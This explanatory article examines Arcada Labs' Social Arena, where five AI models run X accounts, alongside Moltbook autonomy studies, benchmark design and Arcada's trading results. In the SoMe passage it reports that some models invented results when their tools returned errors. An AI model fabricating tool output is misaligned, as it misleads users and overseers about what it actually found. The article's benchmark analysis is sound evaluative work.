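# Social Arena: Arcada Labs' test of AI models running their own accounts on X

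## What Social Arena is and what it first reported

Social Arena is a public competition between AI models on X (formerly Twitter). Each of five models runs its own account without human help, and a website compares the accounts by views, likes and followers. Arcada Labs, a San Francisco startup, opened the competition on 15 January 2026. When The Decoder's *A new benchmark pits five AI models against each other* covered it in February, the most followed account had 76 followers. None of the models had gained "significant organic traction", meaning a growing audience won without payment, promotion or existing fame.

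Public information about Social Arena comes from that one report, which drew on the project's own website. No later standings or lists of newer entrants are known.

### Models, agents and scaffolds

The competing models are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and produce new text in response to input. On its own, such a model does nothing between requests. It cannot open X, look up how many people liked yesterday's post, or start itself an hour later to write another. Software around the model, which engineers call a scaffold, has to supply these abilities. The scaffold determines what information the model receives, which tools it has and when it runs.

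A tool here is an action, such as searching the web or publishing a post, that the model can request by writing a line in an agreed format. The scaffold carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then writes its next request. A model that runs in this loop is an agent. Arena, a separate company that also ranks AI models, similarly describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", another word for the scaffold.

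An agent's behavior also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before anything else. The prompt might describe the model's role, its goal and the limits on its conduct. Two agents built on the same model can behave quite differently if their prompts or tools differ. Comparing models therefore requires keeping everything else the same, which is why Arcada gives all five agents the same system prompt.

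A benchmark is a test that scores models so that people can compare them. Most benchmarks use questions or tasks with known answers. A post on X has no correct answer to check it against, so Arcada scores the models by how people and software on the platform respond.

### The company and its first arena

Grace Li and Kamryn Ohly, friends who studied computer science at Harvard, founded Arcada Labs in 2025 and took it through the summer 2025 batch of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises startups. Li is the chief executive and Ohly the chief technology officer. The Decoder names a third Harvard graduate, Jayden Personnat, as AI lead, and reports that all three had worked at Apple and Nvidia.

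They had not planned to build benchmarks. In *Launch HN*, an August 2025 post on the forum Hacker News, Li, writing as grace77, said the team had been working on an AI engine for making video games and found that the models' code usually ran but the results looked bad. To find out which model produced the best-looking results, they built a small game in which a person sees outputs from competing models and picks the better one. The game drew more interest than the engine and became Design Arena, the company's first product.

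According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, Design Arena now sends a user's request for a website, logo or video to four random models. It shows the results without the models' names, and the user ranks them by choosing between two at a time. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into a ranking of the AI models. It assigns each one a strength and estimates the chance that model *i* beats model *j* as *i*'s strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so a model twice as strong as its rival should win two contests in three. Sacra says a model needs around 200 comparisons for a reliable place in the ranking.

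The founders argue more broadly that models stay bad at whatever nobody scores. *Design Arena*, the company's entry in Y Combinator's directory, says that models can pass bar exams and still put white text on a white background. It attributes this to the lack of any standard for taste, because without a benchmark there is no pressure to improve. Arcada's own website describes the company's purpose more grandly, as engineering "evolutionary pressure for AI to become autonomous in the real world". Social Arena extends the argument from how a page looks to how an account behaves around other users.

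Social Arena lacks the direct comparison used in Design Arena, where one person judges several answers to the same request side by side without knowing who made them. The Decoder also refers to "head-to-head duels" in Social Arena, but it describes five accounts that run in parallel. Each account chooses its own topics, and X determines which users see each post. Readers don't choose between Claude's post and Gemini's. Arcada compares the accounts' totals afterwards.

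Arcada also has customers among the companies whose models it ranks. Sacra estimates that most of its revenue comes from AI laboratories, which pay for private evaluations and for data on what users prefer, and it lists the company's perceived neutrality as a business risk. Index Ventures' *Proving AI in the Real World*, a post of August 2026 in which the investor announced its stake, says that Google used Design Arena to test Gemini 3 before launch and that OpenAI and xAI have evaluated models there as well. All three have a model in Social Arena. There is no sign that Arcada favoured anyone, and it does not hand out the views or the followers. It does write the prompt and choose the tools, which is where an advantage could slip in without anybody intending it. (Index Ventures calls the founders' company Intelligence, and the post does not mention Social Arena.)

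### The rules and the first standings

Arcada set the agents three aims: to build a following, to generate engagement (likes, replies, reposts and similar responses), and to develop a consistent persona, with a steady voice and interests that readers would recognise. Once an hour, each agent goes through a cycle that ends with it choosing to post, reply, like or share. According to the startup, the agents are not told to chase viral content and have to find their own subjects.

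The five entrants were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM 4.7. The same five also entered a trading competition that opened three days before Social Arena. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Arcada's paper about that competition, describes them as frontier-level, meaning among the most capable then available.

| Model | Maker | Cumulative views | Followers | Newer model at Arcada by March 2026 |
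|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | about 86,000 | fewer than 76 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | OpenAI | about 83,000 | fewer than 76 | GPT-5.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | far behind the leaders | 76 | Grok 4.20 (a pre-release version) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | far behind the leaders | fewer than 76 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| GLM 4.7 | Zhipu AI | far behind the leaders | fewer than 76 | GLM-5 |

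A view is counted each time a post is displayed, whether or not anyone reads it, and one person can account for many views. The view counts are also running totals, so an agent that posts often can match one that posts less often but reaches more people each time. The Decoder doesn't give the number of posts, so views per post can't be calculated from its figures.

A report published in February came between 17 and 44 days after the start, so Claude's 86,000 views amount to roughly 2,000 to 5,000 a day, or 80 to 210 for each hourly run. The posts appeared on some people's screens but rarely gained the account a follower. Claude's account had fewer followers than Grok's 76, which works out at more than 1,100 views for every follower gained. The five accounts together had fewer than 380 followers.

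The two measures also rank the models differently. Grok had the most followers but was far from the top in views, where Claude led GPT by about 3,000. A general talent for social media should raise both numbers. With totals this small, the difference may mean very little, but it is a reason not to name a winner.

The results also lack a human baseline. All the entrants are AI models, and The Decoder doesn't compare them with a new human-run account that started on the same day, also without friends or reputation. The standings therefore don't show whether 76 followers after a few weeks is poor for an unknown account that started with none, though it sounds poor next to a celebrity or a well-known company. According to grace77, Li and Ohly did try letting human designers compete with the models in design, but found that people won so easily that the contest was dull.

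All of this describes models that their makers have since replaced. By 6 March 2026, seven weeks after Social Arena began, Arcada's trading competition already included successors to four of the five models, and a pre-release version of Grok 4.20 had been trading there since January. A low score in early 2026 is evidence about those models in that scaffold, but only weak evidence of what current models would do with the same accounts.

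### From the numbers to a judgement on the models

A count of 76 followers might suggest that the models lack social skill, and that they can write code and pass exams but have no sense of what other people find funny, interesting or worth following. Index Ventures makes a similar claim in a post that lists growing an audience among the things models struggle to do, alongside trading and designing usable interfaces. It attributes the difficulty to a lack of practice under real conditions rather than a lack of intelligence. Index has an interest in that explanation because it invested in Arcada Labs, which supplies such conditions, and the post gives no audience figures to support it.

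The conclusion may be true. To get to it from the standings, however, one has to grant four things.

1. The agents acted on their own.
2. Their posts had a fair chance of being seen.
3. The differences between them exceed what chance would produce.
4. The counts measure social skill.

The agents wrote their own posts, but people at Arcada Labs wrote the system prompt, chose the tools and set the hourly schedule, so it is debatable how far the agents acted on their own. If the prompt made all five agents sound like a press office, their dull posts would be evidence about the prompt rather than the models. Sharing instructions makes the contest more even, but one bad instruction would hold back all five models.

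A fair chance of being seen matters because people can't follow an account they have never come across. X decides which posts to show to whom, and it has almost no information about a new account. If X showed the agents' posts to very few people, or to people with no interest in the subject, a witty account and a tedious one could finish with much the same number of followers. X did show people posts by Claude and GPT, but the display counts don't establish how good a chance those posts had of being seen, or whether the other three agents had the same chance.

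Chance mostly affects the ranking. Each model has only one account, and one lucky post can add thousands of views to a total of this size. Showing that Claude is better at this than Gemini would require evidence that the gap would reappear if both started over. The claim that all five did badly is more reliable, because all five would have had to be unlucky separately.

Even with perfect autonomy, equal exposure and a hundred accounts for each model, it would still be unclear whether the counts measure skill. People follow accounts for many reasons, including usefulness, outrage, a famous name and the hope of being followed back, and a good reply that twenty people enjoy adds little to the totals. Arcada has met a similar problem before. Under grace77's launch post for Design Arena, a commenter described a contest to build a website in the brutalist style, which favours bare, plain pages.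 The winning page was glaring magenta and yellow, with almost nothing brutalist about it. The commenter thought it won because it was the most attractive entry, although the contest was supposed to be about brutalist design.

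## What the agents decide and what their operators fix

The Decoder describes the five agents as working "all without human help". That can be true of every hourly run even though people made many decisions before the first one. Below, an agent "chooses" something when the model's output determines it, rather than a person or fixed code.

### The hourly cycle

The published description is detailed enough to write out as a short algorithm:

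1. Once an hour, the scaffold starts the agent.
2. The agent reads what is currently trending on X.
3. It reviews data on how its own account has performed.
4. It researches material it might use.
5. It chooses whether to post, reply, like or share.
6. The scaffold updates the engagement figures, which the agent can use in the next cycle.

By the time the first standings appeared in February, each agent should have gone through this between about 400 and 1,050 times.

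The model chooses the topic, the wording and the type of action. It can probably also choose to do nothing, since The Decoder writes that the agents decide "whether to" act, but the article doesn't mention this option outright. Without it, an agent would have to act 24 times a day and would fill its account with weak posts.

People decide the rest. Arcada chose the prompt, the tools, the schedule and the model versions, and somebody had to set up the accounts on X. These decisions limit what even a very capable model could do. For instance, following other accounts is a common way for newcomers to get noticed, but it isn't among the four listed actions, so if the list is complete, none of the agents could try it.

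The order of the steps may also affect what the agents write about. Arcada says it doesn't tell the agents to chase viral content, yet each run begins with a list of what is already popular. An agent that starts from that list is likely to write about subjects that thousands of larger accounts are posting about at the same time.

### How much the instructions can change

An experiment on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, gives some idea of how strongly the settings an operator fixes shape an agent's behavior. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen agents there for a week. All used OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that lets an owner describe an agent in plain text files. One file sets its personality, another its operating rules, and a third what it should do each time it wakes. The researchers changed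 the personality, the rules or the underlying model, and kept the other two constant.

The personality file, a page of instructions, affected the length of posts and comments more than the choice of model did. Across different personality files on the same model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), the average length ranged from 9 words to 261, a factor of 28. Across different models with the default personality, it ranged from 92 words to 216, a factor of a little more than two.

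The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the instructions, because the researchers had told the tersest agent to speak rarely. They also ran only one agent per setting, and they measured style and the number of communities each agent visited, not audience size. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a poor prompt held back all five Social Arena agents.

The same experiment supports Arcada's decision to use one prompt for all the models. Even with identical instructions, the models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 asked no questions and stayed in one community, while Gemini 2.5 Flash visited eight. However, using a common prompt doesn't show how well any of the models would do with a better one.

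Wilson and colleagues also include the routine their agents followed every 20 minutes. The agent had to answer comments on its own posts, read the 25 newest posts, find three that interested it, comment, upvote, follow agents it had upvoted repeatedly, and save the time of its visit. Only writing a new post was explicitly optional. The agent could therefore choose what to comment on but had little choice about whether to comment. Arcada's cycle looks less restrictive because the agent picks the type of action, although the system prompt could contain similar rules.

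### Feedback without training

After each cycle, a model receives its engagement figures so that it can adjust its strategy. In the cycle that The Decoder describes, this feedback reaches the model as text and doesn't change its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training does change the weights, and the change carries over to every later use of the model.

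If the scaffold shows an agent that its post about octopuses had 900 views and its post about interest rates had 40, the model may well write about octopuses again. If the scaffold leaves those figures out of the next run, the model has no record of them. OpenClaw's default personality file includes this explanation for the agent: "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files are your memory."

How much an agent can learn from its audience therefore depends on how much of the past the scaffold includes in its input. The upper limit is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. In the Moltbook experiment, OpenClaw kept a running session of up to 200,000 tokens for the Gemini and Claude agents but 128,000 for GPT 5.4. When a session filled up, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary.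 Two agents in the same scaffold can therefore remember different amounts, and a summary may omit a joke that did well in the first week. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), another study of Moltbook, notes that the agents' memory files typically don't hold a complete browsing history because of the same limit on context.

Memory also had mixed effects. Wilson and colleagues gave some agents a rule to check each action before taking it. Of these, the agent that kept its memory visited four communities, while the one that lost its memory every session visited eleven. They suggest that an agent without a memory forms no habits. But among the agents free to act on their own judgment, the one with a memory visited eight communities and the one without visited five. Each condition had only one agent, so both differences could be noise.

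An agent next sees Arcada's feedback about an hour after posting, while the post is still collecting views, so an agent that changed course every hour would be reacting to incomplete counts. If the agent saw only account totals, it also couldn't tell which post had produced them.

The Decoder refers readers to the project's website for more of the methodology. It doesn't report how many past cycles an agent sees, whether the agent can keep notes, or whether the figures cover individual posts. An agent that saw only the latest totals could hardly develop a strategy, so its failure to grow would be weak evidence about the model.

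The report also doesn't say whether anyone at Arcada reads posts before they go out. The startup sells evaluations to AI laboratories, so it has an obvious reason to stop their models from posting something offensive. Blocking an occasional harmful post would barely affect the standings, but choosing the best of several drafts would make the results depend partly on the reviewer's taste.

Some human attention is normal even in experiments on autonomous agents. Wilson and colleagues, for example, restarted sessions by hand when the server ran short of resources or the agents hit Moltbook's limits, and occasionally changed how often an agent ran. Such maintenance still counts as "without human help" here, as long as nobody touches the content.

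### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is easiest to grade by what a person still does between one post and the next.

- In a relay, a person writes the posts and software publishes them through an account that passes for an agent.
- In a fixed workflow, a model writes the text, but code determines every step.
- A supervised agent chooses its action and its words, and a person approves them before publication. Truth Terminal, an AI account on X, worked roughly like this in its early days.
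- An unattended agent chooses and publishes without approval, within a goal, a schedule and a set of tools that people gave it.
- A self-directing agent can also rewrite its own standing instructions. OpenClaw allows this if the owner permits it. Wilson and colleagues didn't, because an earlier agent's personality had drifted.

The same model can work at any of these levels. Spinner and Illingworth, in *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, describe a bot built on Claude Opus 4.5, the model that led Social Arena in views. In this bot, Claude decided almost nothing beyond the themes and the wording. Spinner's code fetched recent posts and had Claude extract three to five themes. The code then upvoted the posts those themes mentioned and published a summary, at most four times a day. The bot couldn't reply to anyone, and during development Spinner read each summary before letting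 it go live.

If The Decoder's description is complete, the Social Arena agents are unattended. The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, uses the term "delegated agency" for a similar arrangement on Moltbook, where automated systems carry out instructions that people wrote. It considers such agents closer to directed personas than to independent actors. It also notes that, once running, they respond to other accounts and to whatever the platform shows them, which can produce results that no single person controls.

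Claude and Grok have delegated agency, which is enough to credit them with their posts, since nobody else wrote them. Arcada shares responsibility for their follower counts because of everything it decided beforehand.

### Moltbook and the difficulty of checking from outside

Moltbook shows how little an outsider can establish about what agents decide and what their operators fix. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht started it in late January 2026, and according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, it claimed 1.5 million agents within five days. Only agents were supposed to post, while people could watch. Agents appeared to found a religion and debate their own consciousness, and screenshots of their conversations spread widely, but some of the most popular ones were fake.

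Spinner and Illingworth found that anyone could register an "agent" on Moltbook with one typed command and a post on X, then publish whatever they liked. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), however, describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. 10a Labs counted 4,999 spam posts in one minute on 31 January, probably the work of one operator with a script. Moltbook later added a puzzle that accounts must solve before posting, but a person can solve it too. Other users can't read the files that would reveal an agent's instructions, because they are on its owner's machine.

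However, Platformer reports that the writer Scott Alexander connected his own agent to Moltbook and found that its posts read much like the others there. Agents probably wrote much of Moltbook, but it is hard to know which parts.

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to tell from timing alone whether agents were posting on their own or being prompted by people. Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more for Moltbook. Li reasoned that an agent acting on its own would post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompting it at irregular times would make the intervals uneven.

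The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. It rises as the gaps become less regular. It is 0 if every gap is exactly four hours, and 1 if the standard deviation is as large as the average gap. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as mixed.

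By this measure, 15.3% of active agents were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were mixed. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents counted as active, meaning they had written at least five posts. The autonomous class therefore contains about 1,500 accounts, under 3% of the total. The method does not classify the 82% of agents with fewer than five posts.

### Why irregular posting doesn't reveal a human

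The main difficulty is that, as Li describes OpenClaw, an agent decides whether to post each time it wakes. Even if it wakes on a regular schedule, the timing of its posts depends on what it chooses.

Consider an agent that wakes every hour, as in Social Arena, and posts with probability *p* each time, independently of what it did before. A gap of *k* hours means that it stayed silent *k* − 1 times and then posted, which has probability (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) × *p*. The average gap is 1/*p* hours, and the standard deviation is √(1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing the second by the first leaves

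ratio = √(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.25 the agent posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 hours, and the ratio is 0.87. Li's method would classify it as mixed because it is selective about when to post, even though no person has intervened. To be classified as autonomous, it would need a ratio below 0.5, which means posting on more than three out of four wakings.

With a constant *p*, the ratio never exceeds 1, so this agent wouldn't be classed as human-influenced, though one that reacted to events could be. The three accounts below all publish six posts a day.

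| Account | Who writes the posts | Ratio | Class under Li's cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script publishes one post every four hours | A person | 0 | Autonomous |
| An agent wakes hourly and posts with probability 0.25 | The model | 0.87 | Mixed |
| An agent wakes hourly, posts six times in a row during an evening's sport, then stays silent until the next evening | The model | 1.68 | Human-influenced |

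The measure detects regular posting, and a simple script posts more regularly than an agent that can choose when to post. Li acknowledges that an operator could imitate the rhythm by scheduling prompts, and that the study had no posts of known origin.

For validation, Li relied mainly on a shutdown of about 44 hours after a security breach, when every account lost its login credentials. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as a sign that accounts with people behind them came back first, but says elsewhere in the paper that the scheduled agents resumed first.

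The shutdown may also have distorted the ratio. Li mentions discarding gaps shorter than one second but doesn't mention discarding the outage. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for all fourteen days, except for one 44-hour gap, would have a ratio of about 1.02 and would count as human-influenced. (By the timestamps in the paper's methods section, the outage lasted nearly 68 hours, which would raise the ratio to about 1.56.) Accounts that joined after the restart have no such gap. Unless Li removed the outage, some of the accounts that returned early may have been classed as irregular only because they existed before the shutdown.

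The 15.3% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of Moltbook agents that acted on their own, which could be higher or lower. Li's finding that none of the famous Moltbook stories began with a clearly autonomous account is weaker for the same reason, but the fake screenshots and open registration are good reasons for suspicion even without that finding.

Social Arena's fixed hourly schedule would allow a more direct check for human intervention, because an agent's posts should appear within the few minutes that a run takes. If one account's posts nearly always came between five and ten minutes past the hour, a lone post at 14:37 would suggest that somebody had stepped in, or at least that a run had started late. The check would miss an employee who rewrote a draft in time for its usual slot. To rule that out, Arcada would have to publish logs of what each model wrote alongside what appeared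 on X.

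## How a live competition differs from a fixed test

A fixed benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers can give to any model under the same conditions. In a live benchmark such as Social Arena, models act in a real, changing environment, and their scores come from how it responds. Researchers have tested models' social media skills both ways.

*SoMe* (Xue, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a fixed test built from about 9.2 million posts on 32 platforms, including X and the Chinese service Weibo. Models answer 17,869 prepared questions about this archive, across eight tasks, and never publish anything. In the three tasks about posts, they detect which events people are discussing, summarize a story as new posts arrive, and spot misinformation. In the three about users, they predict how a particular person will interact with a post, what emotion it will provoke, and what comment the person will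 leave. In the other two, they recommend content and answer general questions about posts and users.

Each model has eight tools. It can use them to open a folder of saved posts; search for posts by place and time, by topic, or by user; find the posts or fact-checking reports most relevant to a question; group similar posts; and summarize the groups.

The test covered thirteen models from 2024 and 2025, none of them Social Arena entrants. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 54.3 out of 100, followed by the open model Qwen3-32B at 54.0. Llama 3.1 8B came last with 31.7. The better models nearly always finished a task but often got it wrong. DeepSeek-V3, for example, completed 98.6% of the tasks but averaged 51.4. No model reached 46 on the emotion task, which is the closest to what a Social Arena agent needs, since a writer who can't tell how readers will feel about a post will struggle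 to please them.

Because the test is fixed, Xue and colleagues could also change one thing and measure the effect. On 100 questions, they replaced the tools' responses with error messages. DeepSeek-V3 invented a result in 13% of cases and Kimi K2 in 7%. Such an experiment would be much harder to interpret on X, because the platform would be changing at the same time.

### The case for testing live, and its price

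The usual complaint about fixed tests is that once they are online, later models can be trained on their questions and answers and then score well from memory. SoMe's data are public, and its misinformation task reuses two datasets from 2022. Such leaks don't seem to have helped much on that task, since no model scored above 51, but the answers have had more time to reach the training data of newer models.

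A laboratory can also inflate a score without having the exact questions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. They tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed test with similar prompts. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

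Live events solve part of this problem, because nobody could have trained a model in December on what would be trending on X in late January. But a laboratory can still train on millions of old posts and their like counts, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the case when they write that live markets supply a ground truth that "cannot be gamed or overfitted". Nobody can repeat a live test exactly, either. Xue and colleagues could give a fourteenth model the same 17,869 questions tomorrow, but Arcada can't recreate X as it was in January 2026.

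Fixed tests also stop separating the leading models once they all score close to 100%. A follower count has no such ceiling. In a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, the other traders can improve too. The price reflects what they expect, so a model makes money only where they are wrong. Winning on a $1 contract bought for 99 cents shows very little, but winning repeatedly on contracts bought for 20 cents would be impressive.

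This argument has limits. SoMe is a fixed test, but it was still difficult for the models that took it. Live tests can also become outdated when models improve, as Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows. Until September 2026, one of Arena's measures counted how often an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. The measure gave agents no credit for avoiding mistakes, and the newest models needed fewer corrections, so Arena redefined it.

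Conditions change during a live competition. A model that joins Social Arena in March faces different news and rivals from one that joined in January, so their totals aren't directly comparable. The operators may also change the setup. Zhang and colleagues revised the traders' shared prompt when they saw models fail. If any revision fell within the trial, the later results came from a slightly different scaffold.

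The remaining complaint about fixed tests is that mistakes have no consequences. An agent that misjudges a user's mood on X may lose a reader, whereas a model that does so in SoMe only loses a point. A real environment also contains obstacles that simulations often leave out. Every order went through in simulated trading, but when Arcada's agents traded with real money, their orders often failed because nobody would take the other side at that price.

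Social Arena's agents may affect one another's results, whereas in SoMe one model's answer has no effect on another's score. All five agents start from what is trending on X, and they may compete for the same readers. An agent that liked or replied to a rival's post would add to the rival's engagement.

### The same five models as traders

Prediction Arena is the best evidence of how Arcada's live tests behave over time, because the company has published much more about it than about Social Arena. From 12 January to 9 March 2026, the five Social Arena models and a pre-release version of Grok 4.20 each traded with $10,000 of real money on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on future events.

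Every 15 to 45 minutes, an agent received current prices, its holdings, its recent results and a summary of patterns in its past wins and losses. It could search the web, keep notes for later cycles, and trade. Arcada let an agent put at most 15% of its account into any one market. Staff monitored the runs, but nobody could override an individual trade.

All six lost money. The table gives returns as percentages of the starting money, and the second Kalshi column is calculated from the other two.

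| Model | Kalshi, 12 Jan–14 Feb | Kalshi, 15 Feb–9 Mar | Kalshi, whole period | Polymarket, 9 Feb–9 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | −7.2 | −8.8 | −16.0 | −0.09 |
| Grok 4.20 (pre-release) | −4.4 | −15.6 | −20.0 | −1.85 |
| GPT 5.2 | −11.9 | −8.6 | −20.5 | −0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2 | −18.7 | −25.9 | −2.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | −5.2 | −30.5 | −1.81 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8 | −4.0 | −30.8 | 0.00 (no trades) |

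On 6 February, Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% and looked like a model that could beat the market. Five days later, several related bets lost money at the same time, and its account fell 9% in less than six hours. It still led in mid-February, but GLM 4.7 had overtaken it by the end.

The rest of the order changed even more. The two models that had lost most by mid-February lost least afterwards, while Claude fell from joint second to the largest loss. Some of this may reflect how much each model kept trading, since an agent that stops trading can't lose much more. Even so, anyone who judged the contest on 6 February would have been wrong about the winner and about whether any model could make a profit. The published Social Arena standings come from a similarly early stage.

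Success didn't carry over between trading and X. GLM 4.7 finished first in trading but was far behind in views on X, and Grok 4.1 Fast finished last in trading but had the most followers on X.

### When the exchange matters more than the model

From 9 February, the same six models also traded with real money on Polymarket, another exchange. They could search all of its markets, whereas on Kalshi they had chosen from 29 series of markets that Arcada had picked. Zhang and colleagues report that the models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket and 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks.

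The Kalshi figure appears to cover the wrong period. Over the full 57 days, the six models lost an average of 23.95%. Without Grok 4.1 Fast, which never traded on Polymarket, the average loss was 22.6%. From 15 February onwards, the average Kalshi loss was about 10% of the starting money, based on the paper's phase figures.

The corrected gap is still large. The smallest Kalshi loss in those last 23 days was 4.0%, and the largest Polymarket loss in 28 days was 2.7%. Every model did worse on Kalshi than any model did on Polymarket, so the exchange alone was enough to tell whether an account had lost more than 3%.

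It is harder to say what caused the difference, because the prices, the choice of markets and some of the tools all changed together. The contest was meant to cover politics, finance and sport, but it mostly tested weather forecasting because of the markets on Arcada's Kalshi list. Depending on the model, between 71% and 97% of the bets held until the outcome was known were about the weather. Inactivity may also partly explain the smaller losses on Polymarket, where Grok 4.1 Fast had the best return without making any trades and Grok 4.20 made only 18.

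The change of exchange also affected models differently. Arcada gave some newer models a three-day trial with simulated money. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades on Kalshi and gained 6.0% on Polymarket, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.1% on Kalshi and 10.1% on Polymarket. Three days is far too short to rate either model, but results like these could lead two testers to opposite conclusions about which was better.

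A model's surroundings don't always matter this much. Arena reported in September 2026 that the choice of scaffold for coding agents could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar. But coding tasks usually have a result that someone can check, whereas an account's results on X depend on what the platform shows and who happens to be reading. Arcada has tested its social agents only on X, so their low follower counts can't be compared with results from another platform to see how much is due to X.

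### Blind votes and random assignment

A live test can have much tighter controls than Social Arena's, as Arcada's own Design Arena does. Its *Methodology* describes a small tournament between four anonymous designs. The user compares A with B and C with D. The two winners are then compared, as are the two losers, which settles first and last place. A fifth vote decides between the two designs with one win each.

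Each of the five votes counts toward the Bradley-Terry ranking. The site rates each model at 400 × log₁₀ of its estimated strength, so a model twice as strong as another is rated about 120 points higher. The main charts leave out models with fewer than 50 comparisons.

Paired voting removes much of the trouble with changing conditions. Public taste may shift between January and March, but in each comparison the same person judges both designs on the same day. Hiding the names also keeps a famous brand from winning votes on its name alone. Social Arena has neither protection, and if a profile reveals which model runs the account, some people may follow it for that reason. But a quick vote between two finished designs can't measure whether anyone would come back next week, which is what Social Arena is meant to measure.

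Agent Arena, which Arena opened in June 2026, replaces votes with the behavior of people who are using agents for their own work, such as programming or research. The site assigns a model to each session at random. At launch, Arena scored the sessions on five signals: whether the user marked the task as a success, whether praise outnumbered complaints, whether the agent fixed what the user corrected, how quickly it recovered from a failed command, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. For each signal, the calculation is essentially

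effect of model *m* = average result in sessions with *m* − average result across all models, weighted equally.

Random assignment makes the subtraction meaningful. One user may be patient and another may bring an impossible task, but over thousands of sessions each model gets a similar mixture. Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with every estimate. It counted 128,244 sessions in a single week, which would be more than 1,800 for each of the 69 models it later ranked if they were divided equally, whereas Social Arena has one account per model.

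Arcada could borrow the method by running one account and letting a randomly chosen model write each hour's post. All the models would then share the same followers and history, and differences in likes per post would depend more on the writing. But one of Social Arena's aims is a consistent persona, which this account would not have.

### Publishing only the best attempt

Large numbers of votes don't protect a live benchmark if laboratories can choose which results the public sees. This is Singh and colleagues' central criticism of Chatbot Arena, whose operator was then called LMArena and is now called Arena. Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

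LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed developers to enter unreleased models anonymously. Once a model had enough votes, LMArena privately told the developer its rating and removed the model from the site. Developers could test several variants this way. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. According to the version of the study presented at NeurIPS, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

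A score depends partly on luck, so picking the highest score tends to favor a lucky one. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model, and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high, even though the copies are equally good. Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between.

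In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the difference between the two scores is ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlap. It is noise, but a company benefits from noise when it keeps the best of many scores. LMArena's better argument is that votes cast after release gradually correct a score that was too high by luck. It estimates the advantage from keeping the best score at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as more votes come in.

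LMArena is also right to distrust the larger estimates. Singh and colleagues' simulated gain depends on how much variation they assumed. They put it at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. On favoritism, LMArena says any developer could test as many variants as its systems could handle.

The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first replies avoided the main issue: companies could try dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best. LMArena later promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. By April 2026, Arena also required developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested was the one they would release. This rule doesn't limit how many models a company can test.

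Social Arena has so far given companies little opportunity to run several entries and publicize only the best. Its five entrants were publicly available models with one account each, and there is no sign of hidden extra accounts. But Arcada does work with unreleased models. An early version of Grok 4.20 traded in Prediction Arena under the alias "mystery-model-alpha". If Arcada offered its customers private trials on X, a company could start twenty accounts and publicize the one that caught on. Choosing the best result would probably help a company more than it would in Chatbot Arena, because a single account's success depends more on luck than a rating based on thousands of votes does.

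Arcada could rule this out by announcing every account before its first post and keeping all of them in the standings, including the failures. Singh and colleagues similarly asked Chatbot Arena to publish every result and not allow any to be withdrawn.

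## What organic traction means on X

Readers need to know what X counts and how it chooses posts for a feed to judge whether the agents' posts had a fair chance of being seen.

### What X counts

| Count | What adds one to it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| View | A logged-in user has the post on screen, anywhere on X | Whether the user read it, and how many different people saw it |
| Like | An account presses the heart under a post | The reason, and everyone who enjoyed the post but pressed nothing |
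| Reply | An account answers the post | Whether the answer is friendly, hostile or automatic |
| Repost | An account passes the post on unchanged | Quote posts, which pass it on with a comment |
| Follower | An account subscribes to another account's posts | Whether anyone behind that account still reads them |

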